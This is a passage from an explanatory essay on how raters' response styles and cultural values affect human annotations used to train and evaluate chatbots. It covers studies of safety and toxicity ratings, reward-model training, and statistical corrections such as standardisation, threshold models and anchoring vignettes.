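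Saakyan and colleagues also trained language models to tell sensitive comments from comments that every quadrant considered safe. The better model did this somewhat more accurately than a simple baseline. Models trained this way could also separate safe comments from ones that everyone considered unsafe. The researchers suggest that models learn a richer idea of harm from sensitive comments. A more mundane explanation is that many of these comments are borderline, so small differences in thresholds, or chance, have the most effect on how they are rated.

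### Disagreements that follow the subject

The best evidence that regional differences reflect values comes from ratings of particular comments. One comment in D3CODE calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will take to "wise up". All five raters from Quadrant IV, where values are more traditional, rated it above 0, compared with none of the eight from Quadrant I, where values are more secular.

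Quadrant IV's raters were only slightly more severe overall, considering about 51% of comments unsafe, compared with 48% for Quadrant I. That three-point difference can't explain a vote of five out of five against none out of eight, but a difference in respect for religious institutions easily could.

One comment in CREHate congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from Quadrant I considered it hateful, but only one of five did from Quadrant II, where people put less weight on self-expression and tolerance. Overall, Quadrant II raters were slightly more likely to consider a comment hateful (50% against 44%), so a general difference in severity would predict the opposite result for this comment.

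The researchers chose these two comments as illustrations from several thousand. Even if raters in the two quadrants did not differ in how they judge the Uganda comment, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction about 6% of the time. The split on the church comment is much less likely to be due to chance, but one such split could still occur by chance in a dataset this large. Saakyan and colleagues also say that the connection between such disagreements and the quadrants' values is not always obvious.

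A better test would use all the comments. D3CODE sorts its comments into 11 subtopics, so researchers could let each zone's effect vary by subtopic and check whether this improves predictions for held-out comments. If traditional countries were harsher on attacks on religion but no harsher on ordinary insults, a general response style could hardly explain the difference. The researchers should predict beforehand which subtopics will divide which countries, since it's easy to think of a cultural explanation for almost any difference after seeing it.

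### Germans and Americans

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked participants how far they agreed with statements about a chatbot's answers, a format that is especially open to acquiescence. The 1,095 participants, split about equally between Germany and the United States, each saw five of 1,761 prompts about gender with the chatbot's answers. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each answer showed toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness. The chatbot had no safety training, and some of its instructions told it to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

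Agreement counts as criticism on the first two qualities and as praise on the other three. A group that agrees too readily should therefore score higher on all five. The table shows the full results from the extended version of the paper (2025) as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.58 means the odds of a more agreeing answer were 58% higher than in the comparison group. Asterisks mark significant differences.

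| Group (compared with) | Toxic | Biased | Sensitive | Emotionally aware | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germans (Americans) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
| Black participants (white) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.58* | 1.44* | 1.11 |
| Conservatives (liberals) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.28* | 1.27* | 1.00 |
| Men (women) | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

The fourth figure for Black participants is a 44% increase in the odds, although Ali and colleagues describe it as ratings that were 44% higher. If 30% of white participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 38% of Black participants would.

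The country results show no sign of a large difference in acquiescence. Germans agreed slightly less on four of the five qualities, as expected if they were less acquiescent, but none of the differences is significant. The analysis could not detect a difference in extreme responding, because the researchers had first merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". Americans had used the end points more in the earlier study of fictional characters.

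Acquiescence alone doesn't explain the ratings of Black or conservative participants either. They rated the answers higher on sensitivity and emotional awareness but hardly differed from the comparison groups on toxicity and bias. Black participants' ratings could still fit a mixture of slightly more acquiescence and a slightly better opinion of the answers. The two effects would add up for praise and cancel for criticism. If each were worth 0.15 on the log-odds scale, the total would be 0.30 for praise and 0 for criticism, close to the actual averages of 0.31 and 0.01.

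This close match is weak evidence for the mixture, because two adjustable effects can always match two averages. The mixture also predicts similar increases for all three kinds of praise, but the increase was large for sensitivity and small for helpfulness. Praise and criticism aren't true opposites on this form either, since participants also rated as toxic 21% of the answers they found emotionally aware. Acquiescence is an untested alternative here, and a real difference in how people judge sensitivity seems at least as likely.

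Ali and colleagues favour the second explanation, and cite research showing that Black Americans often pay closer attention to emotional nuance in conversations with AI. That could be true, but closer attention might just as easily make people harder to please. Adding a few reversed statements, such as "This answer ignores the user's feelings", would test the explanation more directly. Each participant already gave 25 ratings, so a reanalysis could include a rough acquiescence index.

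The data may also understate acquiescence. The researchers removed people who gave the same rating on all five qualities, for example "strongly agree" every time. This sensibly guards against careless participants, but it also removes the most acquiescent ones. This filter and other checks on attention and speed excluded about a quarter of recruits. If some groups lost more people than others, comparisons between the groups would be misleading.

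### From group ratings to trained models

Ali and colleagues went further than the other studies by training language models on different groups' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation on seven models, treating higher-rated answers as preferred. GPT-4o-mini then judged the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used for training | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
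| White rather than Black participants | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Women rather than men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |

Both measures run from 0 to 1, so the effects are modest, but they show that a difference between groups of raters can affect a model's behaviour, though not which difference was responsible. Conservative and Black participants may have preferred other kinds of answers, or they may have agreed so readily that answers were emotionally aware that their ratings distinguished less well between good and bad ones. Each participant rated only five randomly chosen answers, so many training pairs probably combined ratings from different people, and differences in how generously those people rated would not cancel out. GPT-4o-mini's judgements of emotional awareness could also be closer to those of white liberals. The researchers did not compare models trained on German and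 American ratings.

A second experiment reduced the five-point toxicity ratings to three points (agree, neutral, disagree) and then to two by dropping the neutral answers. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. Ali and colleagues conclude that finer scales help because they record more of what people think.

The coarser versions of the ratings did worse, which suggests that "strongly agree" carries some information beyond a habit of using the end points. If it were only habit, merging it with "agree" should have done no harm. But merging also creates ties, and dropping neutral answers removes data, so the coarser versions may have done worse only because they had fewer useful pairs. The extended version acknowledges that converting ratings afterwards is not the same as giving people a shorter scale.

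Another experiment compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, using each answer's average rating by 0.229, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The researchers see this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information, but the unanimous ratings were probably too few to train the models well, since raters disagreed in 85% of cases. Averaging removes the disagreement by leaving one rating per answer, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Much of the benefit of extra raters may therefore come from cancelling out individual noise, including differences in scale use.

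The researchers also tried group relative policy optimisation, which used the agree–disagree ratings directly as rewards. For emotional awareness, "strongly agree" earned 1, "agree" 0.8, "neutral" 0.5, "disagree" 0.2 and "strongly disagree" 0. For toxicity, the order was reversed. A participant who tends to say "agree" where others say "neutral" would therefore make the same response look both more emotionally aware and more toxic, adding 0.3 to its reward for emotional awareness and subtracting 0.3 from its reward for avoiding toxicity.

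## Correcting for response style and what correction costs

Researchers can correct for response style after collecting ratings, but only by assuming something about how people would have answered without it. If the assumption is wrong, the correction can erase a real difference or create a false one.

### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction is within-rater standardisation, which the music study used. If a rater's ratings have mean m and standard deviation s, a rating x becomes

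z = (x − m) / s.

Subtracting m removes any tendency to rate everything high or low. Dividing by s removes any tendency to spread ratings widely or bunch them together. This is fair if all raters saw answers of similar quality. Suppose instead that two raters use the scale in exactly the same way, but one rates answers from a good chatbot and the other rates answers from a poor one:

| Chatbot | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised ratings |
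|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 |
| Poor | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 |

Standardising makes the two chatbots' ratings identical, which removes the two-point difference between them. A reward model trained on the standardised ratings would even learn to score the poor chatbot's best answer, which got a 3, above the good chatbot's typical answer, which got a 4.

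Standardising never changes the order of one person's ratings, so this mistake can't happen when the same person rated both answers. A team could subtract a country's mean instead of each person's. That preserves the differences between people in the same country but removes any real difference between countries.

Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, explain that standardising within a person treats everyone as having the same total amount of feeling. If people report how often they laugh and cry, the standardised scores show how much each person laughs relative to how much they cry, but not that some people do more of both. Similarly, a mouse could seem to have a longer tail than an elephant if we measured each animal's tail relative to its body.

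They also tried the procedure on a personality questionnaire that 150 students had completed. Half of its 50 statements had negative wording, which should have made it well suited to the procedure. After standardisation, the statements no longer grouped properly into the same five traits. Researchers normally want a similarity of at least 0.95 between the old and new versions of a trait, and three of the five fell short, the lowest at 0.77.

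*Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias* (Fischer, 2004) reports that standardisation became more common in cross-cultural psychology in the 1990s. Harzing and colleagues report that Fischer warned against using it indiscriminately, especially without a strong theoretical reason to think that differences in averages are bias. They add that it suits only questionnaires that cover many subjects, because a person's average over a few subjects may reflect a real opinion about them. Annotation forms fall far short of that condition, because their questions are much the same throughout.

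### Standardised scores in translation contests

Machine-translation researchers have tried standardisation on a large scale. At WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems, annotators score sentences from 0 to 100. The organisers made this their main method in 2017 and standardised the scores.

At first, each task of 100 sentences included about the same proportion from every system, so annotators saw translations of similar overall quality. In 2019 the organisers began showing many annotators whole documents to give them context. A task then no longer had room for every system, and some annotators saw better translations than others.

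Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows how a standardised score depends on the other translations in the task. If a task's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, a score of 50 becomes 0 after standardisation. The same 50 becomes 0.39 if one very bad translation changes the set to 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 if one very good translation changes it to 25, 50, 75 and 100. A system can therefore gain or lose depending on which other systems its annotators saw.

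To test the effect on real rankings, Knowles deleted some of the scores and re-standardised the rest. If standardising removed only differences between annotators, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order. The table shows how many rankings changed.

| Deleted scores | Sentences without context (21 rankings) | Sentences in documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
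| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places. But in the 2020 English-to-German ranking, Knowles could make one system rank significantly better or worse than another by lowering the scores of the human translations by different amounts, without changing either system's own scores.

One remedy is to calculate each annotator's mean and standard deviation only from sentences that everyone has scored. WMT collected such a calibration set for six language pairs in 2022, and Knowles and Lo (2024) analysed the results in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*. How much this adds to an annotator's workload, proportionally, depends on how much other work they do. The 100 shared sentences made up less than 3% of a typical annotator's work for English to Chinese, but about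 11% for English to Japanese, where annotators did less.

Calibration solves the problem of annotators seeing different material, but standardisation can still exaggerate small differences in scores. One annotator gave all 100 shared sentences scores between 83 and 87. After standardisation, each point from this annotator would count as much as 26 points from someone whose scores had a standard deviation of 20. A point on the slider may be only six pixels wide, so a slight movement of the mouse could look like a strong opinion.

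Standardising also preserves the shape of a person's score distribution. Another annotator placed nearly every score close to one of three tick marks on the slider, and those scores would still form three clumps after standardising.

Annotators also ranked the same sentences in the calibration set differently, which is a bigger problem. The median rank correlation between two annotators was only 0.25 for English to Japanese and 0.14 for English to Chinese. Standardisation can't fix this, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change ranks. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the translations were close in quality. Knowles and Lo consider keeping only annotators who agree with one another, but warn that this could discard valid differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

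Translation researchers have since put more emphasis on having experts mark individual errors and judge how severe each one is, which *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes as the state of the art. This leaves less room for raters' habits than a slider does. But a more recent WMT method still asks for an overall score for each segment, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

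### Estimating the thresholds

Researchers can estimate where people in each country place their thresholds instead of rescaling the ratings. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) applies this method to data on love from 45 countries. Sorokowski and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the average intensity of love rose with a country's development up to a point and then fell.

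The standard method, called the partial credit model, is like the earlier Rasch model but has no term for raters:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − τ_k.

Here θ is how intensely a person experiences love, and τ_k, the threshold between options k−1 and k, is the same in every country. The extended partial credit model also allows for extreme responding. In a simplified version, each country has a number γ. Thresholds below the middle of the scale become τ_k + γ and those above it become τ_k − γ, so a positive γ moves them all towards the centre.

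Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. People whose level of love is θ = 1 would give an average answer of 3.87. In a country with γ = 0.4, the thresholds would be −1.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1.1, and people with the same θ would average 4.07. The standard model would assign them a higher level of love.

In the real data, the adjustment weakened the reported pattern. The curve's coefficient went from −0.06 (95% interval −0.10 to −0.02) to −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.01), so the curve could no longer be distinguished from a flat line. The finding therefore depends on assuming that people in all 45 countries use a nine-point scale in the same way. But the two intervals overlap almost completely, so the change doesn't prove that response style produced the original result.

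The extended model assumes that extreme responding moves the thresholds symmetrically. It also has to use the overall pattern of answers to distinguish someone who chose 9 for every question because they were deeply in love from someone who tends to choose extreme answers. If the model describes that tendency incorrectly, it will misestimate how much response style contributed to the answers.

### Two models of the same habit

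*Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compares two common models of extreme responding on a four-option scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Both models describe each person by an opinion θ and a level of extreme responding η.

In the multidimensional nominal response model, a person weighs all four options at once. The probability of option k is proportional to

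exp(a·s_k·θ + b·e_k·η + c_k),

where s is 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four options and e is 1, 0, 0 and 1. The numbers a and b determine how strongly the answer depends on opinion and on style, and c_k is how popular the option is otherwise. Raising η makes both end points more attractive.

The tree model divides the answer into two decisions. The person first agrees or disagrees, which depends only on θ. Then the person chooses the strong or the mild version, which depends on both θ and η.

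The difference sounds minor, but it affects how many people agree. Take a statement that about one person in ten agrees with, and set up both models to give the same answers when η is 0. Raising η by 1 then has these effects (with a and b at 1.5):

| Model | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree | Total who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, η = 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
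| Nominal, η = 1 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Tree, η = 1 | 73% | 16% | 9% | 1.9% | 10% |

In the nominal model, the people who move to "strongly disagree" come from both mild options, so some of them would otherwise have agreed. In the tree model, no one switches between agreeing and disagreeing.

Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average opinion, but the second group averaged one standard deviation higher in extreme responding. They generated datasets with each model, then analysed them with both models and with a third that ignored response style. The table shows the false difference between the groups that each analysis found, in standard deviations of opinion, when most people disagreed with most of the ten statements.

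| Correction | Nominal data | Tree data |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.51 | −0.34 |
| Tree model | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Nominal model | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Each model works perfectly on data it generated. On data generated by the other model, the tree model corrects too little, and the nominal model corrects so much that the error changes sign. Either is still better than no correction. When opinions were centred on the middle of the scale, all three analyses, including the uncorrected one, got the difference in averages right. The choice of model matters more near the top of the scale, where ratings of good chatbots bunch together.

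The same thing can happen with real answers. In the 2012 PISA survey, students in Costa Rica and Malaysia rated statements about how hard they worked at mathematics. Without a correction, the Malaysian average was 0.36 standard deviations below the Costa Rican average. The tree model reduced the gap to 0.15, and the nominal model reduced it to 0.03, which was not significant. Schoenmakers and colleagues chose these two countries because the models gave different results for them, and they don't claim that such cases are common. The tree model fitted the data best, so 0.15 is probably the best of the three estimates, but an untested model might fit better.

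### Anchoring vignettes

All these corrections infer people's response habits from the same answers they are supposed to correct. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed measuring the habits separately. People use the same scale to rate themselves and a set of anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions like those in the conscientiousness study. Researchers can then correct the self-ratings with a statistical model, or simply recode each one by its position relative to that person's vignette ratings.

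In annotation, chatbot answers that every rater scores could serve as the vignettes. Suppose these are a weak answer V (quality −1.2) and a good answer W (quality 1.2). The next table adds them to the earlier example, in which four raters judged answers X (quality 0.9) and Y (quality 0.2).

| Rater | V | W | X | Y | X recoded | Y recoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Level with W | Between V and W |
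| Extreme | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Level with W | Between V and W |
| Acquiescent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Between V and W | Between V and W |
| Midpoint | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Between V and W | Between V and W |

All four raters now agree about Y. If different people rate X and Y, there are 12 possible assignments. The worse answer won in one of them before recoding and wins in none now. Recoding also loses detail, since X now wins in six assignments instead of eight and the other six are ties. More vignettes would give a finer scale but take annotators more time.

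The vignette method assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to everything else they rate. This is probably the easier of the method's two assumptions to meet in annotation, because annotators judge chatbot answers in both cases, whereas survey respondents have to compare themselves with strangers. It could still fail if annotators are stricter about answers in their own language than about the shared answers in English, as it could for the translators in the study by Licht and colleagues.

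The harder assumption to meet is that everyone sees a vignette as showing the same level of quality. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes* tested health vignettes with 52,388 people in ten countries. People seemed to apply a fairly consistent standard to themselves and the vignettes, but those in different countries and socioeconomic groups saw the same vignettes as showing different levels of health.

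A vignette that fails in this way distorts every rating that depends on it. Suppose annotators in one country find W too blunt and perceive its quality as 0.3 rather than 1.2. With the reference thresholds, they would give it a 3. Recoding would then put Y level with W and X above W, so X and Y would both look better than they do elsewhere, even though these annotators see them as other annotators do. Shared answers that differ in factual errors are therefore safer anchors than ones that differ in tone. But someone who is strict about arithmetic may be relaxed about style, so anchors of one kind may not correct ratings of the other.

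The earlier planted pairs, in which the worse answer has one, two or three mistakes, could also anchor graded labels. If one annotator says "much better" for all three pairs and another says it only for the one with three mistakes, the first annotator's "much better" probably indicates a smaller difference in quality.

### Rater parameters inside the reward model

A developer could also correct for response style while training the reward model. For ratings, the earlier ordinal model needs only one change, which is to replace the fixed quality of each answer with the reward r(A) that the reward model gives it:

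P(rating is k or higher) = σ(s_g·r(A) + c_g − f_g·τ_k).

The loss is the negative log probability of the rating the annotator gave. Training adjusts the reward model together with each group's generosity (c), threshold spacing (f) and responsiveness to quality (s). For graded pairwise labels, the earlier model with decisiveness a, position preference b and thresholds κ works the same way, with r(A) − r(B) in place of d. After training, the developer discards the group parameters and scores the chatbot's answers with r alone.

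Each annotator could also have separate parameters. If each person gives only a few ratings, the developer should pull their parameters towards the average for their country. Otherwise, a few odd ratings could make someone look very harsh.

The method fails in a nested design. If only Korean annotators rate Korean answers, adding 0.5 to their c and subtracting 0.5/s from the reward of every Korean answer leaves all the probabilities the same, so the result depends on arbitrary details of training. To avoid this, annotators from more than one group have to rate some of the same answers.

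The earlier Rasch models of hate speech already do the statistical half of this, by estimating raters and comments together. *Rating the Raters* also shows how to add raters later by keeping the comments' scores fixed and estimating only the new raters' severity. A developer could do the same when hiring annotators in a new country.

But those models estimate scores for comments that people have already rated, whereas a reward model has to score new answers. The reward-model experiments with HelpSteer and PRISM included no parameters for how raters use the scale, so they can't show whether such parameters would help. No one has tested whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward would be better, either.

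A first test could use simulated annotators with known thresholds, to check that training recovers the right rewards. With real annotators, rater parameters will almost certainly improve predictions of those raters' own labels, because knowing that someone is harsh helps to predict a harsh rating. The developer should therefore drop the parameters and check whether r alone better predicts something independent of rating habits, such as whether a program runs or which answer new annotators choose.

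### When a correction changes who counts

Estimating decisiveness has a less obvious cost when tastes differ. Suppose two equally large groups compare A with B. In the first, 73% choose A. In the second, 62% choose B. On other pairs, where the groups agree on the better answer, the second group has been half as decisive (a = 0.5). Three reasonable methods give three different results:

| Method | Reward of A minus reward of B |
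|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry model | 0.22 |
| One shared reward, with decisiveness parameters | 0.56 |
| Separate rewards for each group, divided by decisiveness and averaged | 0 |

If the second group feels as strongly as the first but answers hesitantly, the preferences are 1 and −1, so 0 is the right average. If the second group cares half as much, the preferences are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25, close to the plain model's result. The method with decisiveness parameters gives the wrong answer in both cases. It assumes there is one true reward, so it treats the groups' disagreement as error and gives more weight to the more decisive group. That is sensible when people are checking arithmetic, but it would be a bad way to decide whether answers should be formal or friendly.

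Standardising ratings changes people's influence in a different way. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the average ratings favoured mentioning the grant because a minority's strong preference outweighed the majority's mild one. If we standardise each student's two ratings, the preferred answer gets 0.71 and the other gets −0.71, however strong the preference. The average becomes −0.35 for the answer that mentions the grant and 0.35 for the one that doesn't, so the ratings now favour the majority's choice.

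With more ratings per student, standardising would do less harm. A student who gave a 5 and a 1 on this question, and mostly 3s and 4s on others, would still show a strong preference here. But dividing by the standard deviation would still give every student the same total spread, so a student who cares a lot about most questions would have no more influence than one who is mildly interested in all of them.

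There are good arguments for that kind of equality. It stops people from gaining influence by favoring the ends of the scale, and it removes any reward for exaggerating. It also resembles voting, where people who feel strongly don't get extra votes. The argument against it is that some people have more at stake, and a chatbot that ignores this will serve them badly.

More ratings won't show whether annotators feel strongly or just favor the ends of the scale, because both can produce the same numbers. Giving annotators equal influence seems a reasonable default for matters of style, where overruling a strong preference does little harm. For advice about money, health or safety, a developer would do better to find out what depends on the answer than to infer it from how far annotators moved a slider. For example, the developer could ask students rating advice about a grant whether they are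 eligible for it.

### Reporting several corrections

Because it isn't clear which correction is best for a given dataset, Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several plausible ones and reporting how much the result changes. An annotation team could train separate reward models on the raw ratings, on ratings standardised with a shared calibration set, and on ratings corrected with two different threshold models. It should choose the corrections before seeing any results, so that it can't keep trying new ones until it gets a convenient answer.

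The most useful number to report would be the percentage of prompts, for each language, on which the reward models rank different answers first. If it is 1%, the choice of correction hardly matters for selecting answers. If it is 20% in Korean and 2% in English, the team should ask new Korean annotators to directly compare the top-ranked answers to those Korean prompts.

Comparisons between countries need a separate check because a correction can barely change individual scores and still reorder national averages, as it did in the study of conscientiousness. The team should report the full range of estimates for these comparisons. For Costa Rica and Malaysia, it should report a gap of 0.03 to 0.36 standard deviations and explain why it prefers 0.15.
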